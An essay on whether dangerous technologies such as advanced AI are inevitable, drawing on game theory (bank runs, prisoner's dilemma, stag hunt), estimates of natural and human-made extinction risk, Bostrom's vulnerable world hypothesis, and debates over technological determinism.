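# Is Dangerous Technology Inevitable? Determinism, Competition and Human Choice in the AI Race

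## The question and the ideas needed to discuss it

Philosophers, historians and economists have long disagreed about how far people control the technologies they create. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a largely fixed path that human decisions change little. Its critics reply that the path depends on laws, markets and particular people, and that different decisions would have changed it. The disagreement matters in practice when a technology could cause a catastrophe, because people who believe they cannot influence its development have little reason to try.

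In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Few people have more say over the pace of AI. If AI later caused a disaster, would that be something these people had done, or something that had happened to them?

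### Caused, intended and avoidable

People often confuse three claims about an AI disaster: that human acts would cause it, that nobody would intend it, and that nobody could have avoided it. It doesn't follow from nobody wanting the disaster that nobody could have avoided it, or from people causing it that they could have refrained.

A bank run shows why we can't conclude that an outcome is unavoidable just because it is unwanted. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) describes a bank with 100 depositors who have each put in $1. The bank invests the money in projects that return $1 for each dollar if it pulls out early and $2 if it waits. It offers depositors $1.28 if they withdraw early and about $1.81 if they withdraw late. Twenty-five depositors turn out to need their money early. Paying them uses up $32, the other $68 grows to $136, and the 75 who waited get about $1.81 each.

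Now suppose that a depositor with no need of cash expects 60 people to withdraw early. Paying them would take $76.80, and the remaining $23.20 would grow to only $46.40, or $1.16 for each of the 40 who waited. That is less than the $1.28 the depositor could get by withdrawing early, so it is better to withdraw too. Diamond calculates that this is true whenever a depositor expects more than about 56 percent to withdraw. If everybody expects a run, they all withdraw, and the bank fails because it owes $128 and has only $100.

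The depositors' withdrawals destroy the bank, though every one of them would have preferred it to survive. Governments can prevent this by guaranteeing deposits, because a depositor who doesn't need the money yet then has no reason to withdraw it, whatever the others do. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) made the theoretical case for such insurance half a century after the United States introduced it. In a 2017 interview with Dybvig for the Olin Blog, the dean of his business school said the American scheme had seemed quite effective from the Depression to the financial crisis of 2008.

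Whether an event can be avoided depends on who is trying to avoid it. A depositor who sees the queue and stays at home loses her dollar without stopping the run. Lawmakers could stop it, and so could the depositors if they could act together. The philosopher Beardsley (1971), in *Inevitability in History*, offered a definition that allows for this. On his account, one event made a later one inevitable if, after the earlier event and because of it, nothing in the power of the people who opposed the later event would have prevented it. His example was the claim that the Tet offensive of early 1968 made the withdrawal of American troops from Vietnam inevitable. By his definition, this means that the people who wanted the troops to stay could not have kept them all there. It does not mean that the troops would have started home no matter what anyone did, since somebody had to want them home and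 give the orders.

In judging whether an outcome was inevitable, Beardsley considered what its opponents could have done together as well as individually. By that standard, a run on an uninsured bank is not inevitable as long as somebody could still guarantee the deposits, even though every depositor is right to feel helpless. He also pointed out that inevitability is a strong claim, because one well-supported example of something the opponents could have done that would have worked is enough to refute it. He admitted that such examples are hard to establish, since they depend on what would have happened if the opponents had acted differently.

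The opposite mistake is to infer from "people did it" that "people could have done otherwise". Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) includes a remark by the philosopher about Marx's theory of history that challenges this inference. If the revolution is inevitable, Cohen wrote, that is because of what rational people are bound to do, not in spite of it. One can accept this reasoning without accepting that a revolution will happen. Similarly, showing that human decisions would produce an AI disaster does not show that people were ever likely to decide differently.

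Avoidability also differs from contingency. An outcome is contingent if it would have been different had some earlier decision or event been different. Beardsley imagined a blunder with nerve gas that made the continental United States uninhabitable, so that the troops would have been better off in Vietnam. The withdrawal was contingent on no such accident happening. But nobody would call it avoidable for that reason, because no opponent of withdrawal could have used such an accident to prevent it.

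### What "inevitable" can mean

People who call a technology inevitable may be making claims of very different strength. The weakest is that it will arrive eventually. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay on the website of the AI company Mechanize, argues that bans and other barriers "only delay the inevitable". This claim allows for a delay of decades, and it is hard to test because a defender can count every restraint so far as a delay.

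The claim that a technology will arrive eventually doesn't support the stronger claim that it will arrive soon. The difference is easy to miss, but it can be all that matters. Someone who wants ten more years to make AI safe would count a ten-year delay as a success, even if the technology still arrives.

Even if an invention is inevitable, its specific form may not be. In *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) argues that the incandescent light bulb was bound to appear in roughly the era it did, since inventors had produced 23 versions before Edison's, but that a coil of tungsten in an oval glass bulb was not. His more telling case is a formula for calculating the critical mass for a nuclear chain reaction. Six teams of physicists found it independently and in secret during the Second World War. They wrote it differently and made different assumptions, and four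 of them treated it as mere theory. Only two built it into their experiments, and one of those made the bomb. So even if the discovery was certain, it did not determine what people did with it. This matters for AI because the danger may lie in details, such as how carefully developers test a system before release, while the evidence of simultaneous invention bears mostly on whether the general idea was inevitable.

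Last, an outcome may be certain unless institutions change. The ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to all, on which each herdsman keeps adding cattle until the grass is gone. Levine, in *against inevitability*, lists Hardin's essay among social theories that stress inevitability, and Hardin did borrow the phrase "the inevitableness of destiny" for it. But the ruin depends on the pasture being open to all. If someone fences it, or the herdsmen set and enforce quotas, the argument no longer holds. Beardsley noticed a related habit in historians, who may call an event inevitable when they have considered only the lawful or constitutional ways of stopping it. People who say nobody can stop the AI race may likewise mean that nobody can stop it under present law, which is a much weaker claim.

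### Externalities and Nash equilibrium

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes Hardin's herdsmen, who share a pasture. Each extra cow benefits only its owner, while all the herdsmen share the damage to the pasture. As an invented example, suppose there are ten herdsmen, and an extra cow earns its owner $100 but does $300 of damage, or $30 to each herdsman. A herdsman who adds a cow gains $70 overall. But if all ten add one, each earns $100 and bears $30 of damage from each of the ten cows, which leaves him $200 worse off than before.

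The $270 of damage that the owner does to the other nine is an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. The situation is a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Not every externality produces a collective-action problem, since a factory that pollutes a river may hurt only the people downstream without hurting its owner.

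Once all ten cows are on the grass, a herdsman who removes his own loses $70. Game theorists call this situation a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and a game can have more than one. Diamond's bank has two, one in which only the 25 needy depositors withdraw and one in which everyone does. What could prevent a bad outcome depends greatly on whether it is the only equilibrium or one of several, and two small games show why.

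### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two prisoners. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) recasts the story as a joint project in which Susan and Roberto each choose how hard to work. In each cell, Susan's payoff comes first.

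| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Susan: high effort | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Susan: low effort | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

If Roberto works hard, Susan gets 8 by slacking and 7 by working. If he slacks, she gets 6 by slacking and 5 by working. So she slacks either way, and he reasons the same way. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to slack, which gives them 6 each when they could have had 7 each by working.

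In the stag hunt, Artemis and Calliope each choose whether to hunt a stag or rabbits. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch rabbits alone. Farrell and Rabin take their version from the game theorist Robert Aumann.

| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis: stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis: rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Calliope hunts stag, Artemis does best to cooperate and hunt stag too, for 9 instead of 8. If Calliope hunts rabbits, Artemis should do the same, for 7 instead of 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting rabbits are therefore equilibria, and the obstacle to the better one is mistrust. That obstacle can be large, since with these payoffs Artemis should hunt stag only if she is at least seven-eighths sure that Calliope will.

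Suppose the players can talk before they act, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. Susan promises to work hard. Even if Roberto believes her, they each do best by slacking, so the promise changes nothing. But if Artemis promises to hunt stag and thinks that Calliope believes her, she does best by keeping her promise. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing.

Aumann was not persuaded. If Artemis plans to catch rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then has the rabbits to herself and gets 8 instead of 7. She would therefore promise to hunt stag whatever she planned to do, so her promise tells Calliope nothing. This objection depends on the extra point Artemis gains. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a hunter who catches rabbits gets 3 whatever the other does, and so gains nothing by lying. Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's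 logic but suspected that talk would still help.

In *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, Charness (1998) tested how messages sent before a game affect cooperation, using 162 participants at a university in Barcelona who played anonymously for money. In stag hunts with no messages, players chose the cooperative move 35 percent of the time. When one player first sent a written note promising to cooperate, both the sender and the receiver cooperated 94 percent of the time. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of note, senders promised to cooperate 80 percent of the time, but 90 percent of all choices were defections.

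The stag-hunt result is less solid than it looks. When senders had to choose their move before writing the note, and receivers knew this, cooperative play after a promise fell to 52 percent. Charness also reports an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which both players sent messages at once, and cooperation rose only from 19 to 42 percent. So a promise can help in a stag hunt, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation.

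A small change in payoffs can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If Susan or Roberto loses 2 points for slacking while the other works, the 8s in the first table become 6s, and working hard becomes the best reply to hard work. Guilt can have the same effect as the fine. Farrell and Rabin cite studies in which people playing for moderate stakes behave as though they want to cooperate if the other does, although Charness's players mostly did not.

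Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gives the popular view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Its reason is that everyone may be safer if all slow down, but any company that slows alone risks defeat. This is also true of the stag hunt, where Artemis does badly if she hunts stag alone. To tell which game the companies are in, we need to know whether a company would still want to race once it was confident that its rivals had slowed.

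Formal treatments disagree on the same point. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two rival economies, each of which values its own AI capability minus some multiple of the other's. Each then does better by racing than by pausing, whatever its rival does. The formula has no term for a disaster that would strike both. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which concerns a race between states to build superintelligent AI, makes that shared danger central and concludes that the race is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma.

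### Four positions

There are roughly four views about where a catastrophe would come from, and a person can hold more than one. The first, held by Barnett and colleagues, is that the technology will arrive whatever anyone decides. The second, found in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, is that competition pushes rivals into an outcome none of them wants, and will keep doing so until their incentives change. The third is that the race is itself a choice, and that calling it inevitable helps to cause it. *The Manhattan Trap* supplies the strategic part of that argument. The fourth is that identifiable people are responsible for the harm even if nobody intended it. This view underlies a complaint on the Cosmos Institute's blog that Barnett and colleagues use inevitability to argue that people who choose to speed up harmful technologies are not at fault.

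## Why the largest risks are thought to come from people and not from nature

All four of these positions assume that the catastrophe to worry about would come from something people made. That assumption needs an argument, because species also die out from natural causes. More than 99 percent of all species that have ever existed are extinct, and species were dying out long before humans existed. Natural risk is the chance of catastrophe from causes people did not create, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and anthropogenic risk is the chance of catastrophe from things people do or build. The best reason to think natural risk is smaller is that humanity has already survived it for a very long time.

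### The record of survival

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's long record of survival to estimate an upper limit on the rate of extinction from natural causes. Adding up the probabilities of known natural dangers would miss any that scientists have not discovered. The survival record accounts for those as well, because our ancestors had to survive them too.

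The model assumes a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that humanity goes extinct, given that it has survived so far. If the rate is μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). If the rate from natural risks were 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,500 a year, humanity's chance of surviving the 200,000 years it has existed would have been e^(−13.8), or about one in a million. A rate one-sixth as high, about 1 in 87,000 a year, would have given it a one-in-ten chance.

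A longer record rules out lower rates. The table gives the results for three possible starting points, with the rates rounded.

| Start of the record | Length | Annual rate that makes survival a 1-in-10 chance | Annual rate that makes survival a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
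| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row treats earlier human species as part of the same record, so it assumes they faced much the same dangers. All these figures measure how unlikely our survival would be at a given rate. The probability that the rate is that high also depends on what one believed before looking at the fossils.

An obvious worry about this argument is that only a species that has survived can date its own fossils. Its members will find that their ancestors survived, even if most species like ours go extinct early.

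Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this worry by modelling how long a species takes to develop science. Suppose that nature typically destroys a species like ours within 1,000 years, and that developing science typically takes a million years. The few species that succeeded would nearly all have done so unusually fast, because slower ones would have died out first, and they would look back on only about 1,000 years of history. A species with a history of 200,000 years therefore has good evidence that its world is fairly safe. In the simplest version of the model, correcting for the bias raises the one-in-a-million bound from 1 in 14,500 to about 1 in 12,000 at most.

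This reply fails if science takes a fixed time to develop. If every species needed 200,000 years, every scientist anywhere would find a record at least that long and learn nothing from it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This shows that the timing can vary, but it doesn't show that humans could have had science 100,000 years earlier.

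A better check uses species whose survival did not affect whether anyone would be here to study them. The highest estimate the paper cites for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year for each species. That is well below the rates the 200,000-year record rules out.

### From natural risk to anthropogenic risk

The bound applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so it does not cover nuclear weapons, which have existed only since 1945. Some dangers combine natural and human causes. Modern travel could turn a local disease into a global one, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack.

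The survival argument shows only that natural risk is low. To argue that anthropogenic risk is high, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer a rough calculation. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, which is more than four times their most cautious upper bound on annual natural risk. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and 1962 was not a typical year.

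The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote that paper, gave a fuller set of estimates in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. He put the chance of one in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10,000 from natural causes and about 1 in 6 from human causes. He rated AI whose goals conflict with ours as the largest single risk, at 1 in 10. He gave 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

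The two totals rest on very different evidence. The natural total is close to what the fossil record supports, since 1 in 870,000 a year is about 1 in 8,700 a century. The anthropogenic total is a judgement, because there is no long record of civilizations with advanced AI to show how often they end in catastrophe. Ord offered his numbers as best guesses that show only the right order of magnitude.

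Ord's estimates also account for the efforts he expected people to make to reduce the risks. He wrote that the estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. The 1 in 6 figure is therefore partly a forecast of human decisions, not a fixed property of the technologies.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of the four risk figures had changed much. He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, and he saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI. For AI, he considered the growing race between large companies bad and the new interest from governments good.

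In discussing climate change, he distinguishes two ways an estimate of risk can fall. Emissions were on a lower path than the worst projections partly because people had acted. But scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. That part of the risk had been lower all along, since nobody had made the climate less sensitive.

People can control some natural dangers too. If they could deflect an asteroid and failed to, they would be partly to blame for the impact.

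### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has so far avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than care.

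Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb with it turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had required only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have to explain why, which would spread the idea. Even if he convinced the American government to ban nuclear research, dismissed physicists would speculate about the reason, and some would work it out, as would scientists abroad. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might try to confiscate glass and batteries, but both are too common for that to work. Sooner or later extortionists, fanatics and people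 who just wanted to see what would happen would have the bomb.

In actual history, nobody decided that nuclear weapons should be hard to make. Bostrom's worry is that a later discovery will be less forgiving. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

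- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

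Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. This is much less severe than extinction. Humanity could have survived several natural disasters of that size, so at this level it is less clear that technology is a greater source of risk than nature, as Bostrom accepts.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

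Bostrom's typology sorts the dangers by who does the damage and why.

| Type | Example | Who does the damage | Why they do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few individuals or small groups | They want destruction, and the means are easy to get |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | A few powerful actors, usually states | Each has a strong incentive, such as fear of being struck first |
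| 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real one | A great many people, each adding a little | Each gains something by it |
| 0 | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | People who believe the benefits outweigh the risks | They are mistaken about a hidden danger |

Accidents can belong to more than one of these types. In 1942, for example, the Manhattan Project physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Further calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test confirmed this. But such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a bomb would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

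Bostrom imagines that Teller's colleagues had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to be sure. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. If the atmosphere had then caught fire, nobody would have intended it, but Bostrom would class the disaster as Type 2a because a failure to coordinate caused it. He reserves Type 0 for cases in which the people involved would have gone ahead even if they could have coordinated.

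For AI, this distinction affects whether an agreement between companies could prevent a disaster. It could if a company would otherwise release a dangerous system because it feared a less careful rival. If every company mistakenly believed the system was safe, an agreement would help only if it also made them look harder for dangers. Bostrom cites the race to build superintelligent machines as a possible real case of Type 2a, in which the leading developer must either launch its AI before it is safe or give up its lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

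### What nature fixes and what people decide

In Bostrom's urn metaphor, nature determines which technologies are possible and how destructive they are, while people decide whether to draw from the urn and how to organize themselves when they do. A discovery that devastates one civilization might therefore do little harm to another with better institutions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the view of AI risk as "cosmic dice". Bostrom's hypothesis does not require that view either, because a civilization can change its odds.

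The order in which technologies arrive can affect risk even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, which is roughly Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. A vaccine that arrives before an engineered virus is far more useful than one that arrives ten years after it. Bostrom therefore recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, and notes that this policy is compatible with plausible forms of technological determinism.

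Nature may also contribute less to the risk than the urn metaphor suggests. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) says he once thought that the laws of physics and a civilization's existing technology determined whether simple, ruinous technologies exist. He came to think that the answer also depends on accidents of history. Whether a new molecule can start a pandemic, for example, depends on what existing immune systems can recognise.

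### Objections to the hypothesis

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković objects that the urn makes invention look like blind chance. A car mechanic cannot know every detail of an engine, but has a good enough mental map to judge which parts are likely to fail. He thinks researchers could likewise map the space of possible technologies, find the black balls and leave them in the urn.

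Bostrom partly allows for this by suggesting that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour. He also names some that people should already leave alone, such as a laser method that could make uranium enrichment easier. But locating a black ball precisely may take most of the work needed to draw it.

Nielsen explains why with an imaginary planet. It has a carbon dioxide atmosphere, so ordinary fires are unknown, and its surface is covered in magnesium sand with a thin protective coating. With a little oxygen and an intense spark, someone could start a fire that spread across the planet. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they understood the chemistry, and by then they would also know how to start such a fire.

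The hypothesis is also hard to test. It predicts devastation "at some point", so a century without devastation would not refute it. If civilization survives a terrible invention, a defender can say that it must have sufficiently left the semi-anarchic condition. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and claims only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. I see no good answer to that claim in the survival record, which doesn't cover inventions nobody has made yet.

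Others doubt that enough people want to destroy civilization. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* points out that terrible acts already seem fairly easy but rarely happen. It concludes that such acts may be harder than they look, the people who want to commit them may be less competent than feared, or existing precautions may work. Terrorists with a political aim may also be open to negotiation.

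Bostrom would reply that a very small fraction is enough. If one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon, that is about 8,000 people worldwide. For some technologies a single person would be enough, so he estimates that halving the number of such people might cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. This answers the objection for weapons that almost anyone could make, but it is a much weaker answer for weapons that still require a skilled team and a laboratory.

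Another criticism is that the urn metaphor focuses on single inventions. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that a certain kind of complexity can make a society so fragile that the fragility is itself a source of catastrophic risk. Such a society might collapse without any single invention causing it.

### Objections to the remedies

Bostrom thinks only two remedies would work across most of the dangers: policing good enough to stop almost any individual from committing mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. To show what the policing might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts human officers to anything suspicious in the recordings. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of global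 output.

He argues that waiting for a clear threat before building such a system is risky, because it would take years to build and there might be only days of warning. He does not say that governments should build it, and he does not judge in his paper whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers.

The forum essay replies that even well-run surveillance would discourage unconventional thinking, and that people who trusted it might neglect other defences. In the wrong hands, surveillance could keep a totalitarian government in power indefinitely. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and suggests designing the system so that it operates only if several independent parties consent, but he leaves open how likely this is to succeed.

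Ćirković adds that surveillance could create more of the people it is meant to catch, because oppression can turn its victims against humanity. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who suffers in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Because the example is fictional, it is not evidence of how common the effect is. Ćirković also accepts that something like the panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky enough world.

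In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) fear that a global security elite would pursue its own interests in humanity's name and strengthen existing international hierarchies. Bostrom can answer that his argument supports only the powers needed to prevent devastation. But he also says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a single superpower able to impose its will on everyone else would in theory be enough, which is very close to what Hobson and Corry fear.

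Surveillance of individuals would do little about a race between states, since the states doing the watching would be the ones with the incentive to race. Bostrom thinks that stronger control over their own citizens might even make conflict between states worse. A Type 2a danger calls for a way to make agreements hold, and the history he cites is mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Governments did, however, deal successfully with ozone-destroying chemicals through the Montreal Protocol, without a world government.

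## The view that technology arrives whatever anyone decides

Treaties and surveillance would be of little use if people had no real control over which technologies they develop. Barnett and colleagues come close to saying that people have no such control. In their October 2025 essay, they write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever it chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever obstacles it meets.

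The three founded Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. They have a commercial interest in the conclusion, but whether the argument succeeds depends on its premises.

### The argument from Mechanize

The argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have made a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. A chart of these dependencies is called a tech tree, a term that Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* traces to a 1980 board game. Barnett and colleagues say that people discover the tree rather than design it.

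They also argue that once the prerequisites for an invention exist, the invention soon follows. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. In the spring of 1937, Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart. Their AI example is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train it first existed around 2020.

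Societies that had no contact with each other also arrived at similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for over 10,000 years. Yet Aztecs and Europeans both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

The argument so far concerns which technologies people can invent, but the essay's case also depends on which ones they can refuse. Societies have restricted nuclear power and human cloning. Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power had good substitutes, such as coal and gas, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. They argue that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick, overwhelming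 economic or military advantages.

They think AI that replaces workers meets this condition. A vacuum cleaner helps someone clean a room, but the person still has to be there. A thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. If the same is true of virtually every job, companies and countries that refuse full automation will fall behind. They write that the only real choice is "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves, or to wait ...".

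Even an inevitable technology can be worth delaying, so inevitability alone would not be a reason to hurry. Those who call full automation inevitable base their case for speed on a separate claim, that it would bring enormous wealth and medical cures.

### Older versions of the view

Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) split this idea into the questions of whether technology develops in a fixed sequence and whether a given technology produces a particular kind of society.

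Heilbroner cautiously argued that technology develops in a fixed order. He observed that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that technology rarely leaps ahead. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500, for example, or trying to get power from the atom in 1700. He also thought scientists could predict in general terms what would be possible 25 or even 50 years ahead. He admitted that none of this was proof.

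His explanation of why technologies would arrive in sequence is more convincing. People cannot build a machine they do not understand, or one whose parts their other industries cannot make. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but it was an expensive toy. James Watt and Matthew Boulton needed large iron cylinders accurate enough to fit a piston. Making them required a metalworking industry, which took generations of accumulated capital to build.

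Heilbroner was more hesitant on the second question, and recommended what the philosopher William James had called "soft determinism". Factories need workers who keep fixed hours and managers who supervise them. But the Soviet Union had much the same machines as the capitalist countries, so Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written "industrial manager". The hand-mill supports Marx's claim even less. The sociologist MacKenzie cites work by the historian Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills, because central water mills made it easier to collect dues from the peasants.

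Heilbroner also thought that society influences which technologies succeed. Interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but neither country adopted them. They succeeded in America, where the government supported them and labour was expensive. He concluded that technological determinism is a problem of a particular period, in which markets have unleashed technical change and the means of controlling it are still rudimentary. If so, better public control would make determinism less true, whereas Barnett and colleagues think such control can only delay a technology.

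The historian Thomas Hughes proposed a view he called technological momentum, which falls between determinism and its opposite. He studied large systems such as electricity supply. *Technological Determinism*, a set of lecture notes from New York University, explains that he counted utility companies, investment banks and regulatory laws as parts of such a system, along with the transformers and power lines. In Hughes's account, people can shape a young system fairly easily. As the system grows, it acquires trained staff, invested money and organizations that want it to continue, and it then shapes society more than society shapes it.

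One of his examples was a dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama. The American government began it during the First World War to power the production of nitrates for explosives. The war ended before the dam was finished, and better ways of making nitrates appeared. Because the dam was already there, people looked for another use for it, and in 1933 it became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government programme for developing the region. The dam had become harder to abandon as more money went into it, though none of this was inevitable from the start.

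Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease. He noted that this could be false even if research continued, because some possible technology might be too difficult ever to develop, or people might never develop one that they could have developed. The conjecture concerns the very long run and doesn't specify when capabilities will arrive, in what order, or who will have them first, so it could hold even if dangerous AI arrived a thousand years after the methods for controlling it.

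### Laws, norms and unintended effects

These views differ enough that calling them all determinism can mislead. The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three senses of the word in an essay for the collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith 1994). In the first, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology allow only one future course, whatever people want. In the second, people have come to judge technology only by norms such as efficiency and productivity, so their other values no longer affect what gets built. In the third, technology has effects that nobody foresaw or can control.

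Bimber argued that only the first is really technological determinism. People can change their norms, at least in principle, and human acts of all sorts have unintended effects, with or without machines. The table applies his distinction to the claims above.

| Claim | Closest of Bimber's senses | What people could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Physical constraints fix the order of inventions (Barnett and colleagues) | Laws | The speed |
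| Economic incentives make refusal impossible (Barnett and colleagues) | Norms | The incentives, through laws or agreements |
| Production technology follows a rough sequence (Heilbroner) | Laws, but only in societies that pursue such technology | Whether to pursue it and where to apply it |
| Large systems gain momentum (Hughes) | Unintended effects | A lot early on, less later |
| Every important capability eventually arrives (Bostrom) | None exactly, since it depends on research continuing | The timing, the order and whether research continues |

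Barnett and colleagues merge the first two claims when they refer to "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives". Governments can't change physical laws, but they change incentives whenever they tax, subsidize or ban something, so whether an incentive is unavoidable is a political question. An AI disaster that nobody wanted would be an unintended effect, and it could happen even if technology had no fixed course.

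According to the description of Smith's collection, historians who have closely studied the origins of technologies generally think that technologies are social products open to democratic control. The main evidence against this view is simultaneous invention.

### How common is simultaneous invention?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, photography and the telephone. In a passage that Kelly quotes, they suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once the railway and the electric motor existed.

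The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and that single discoveries need explaining. He thought many discoveries look single because researchers drop a problem when they hear that someone else has solved it. Kelly cites surveys that support Merton's view. In 1974 Warren Hagstrom asked 1,718 American academic scientists whether anyone had ever anticipated their work. Forty-six percent said it had happened once or twice, and another 16 percent said three times or more. In another survey, 64 percent of 203 British high-energy physicists said it had happened at least once.

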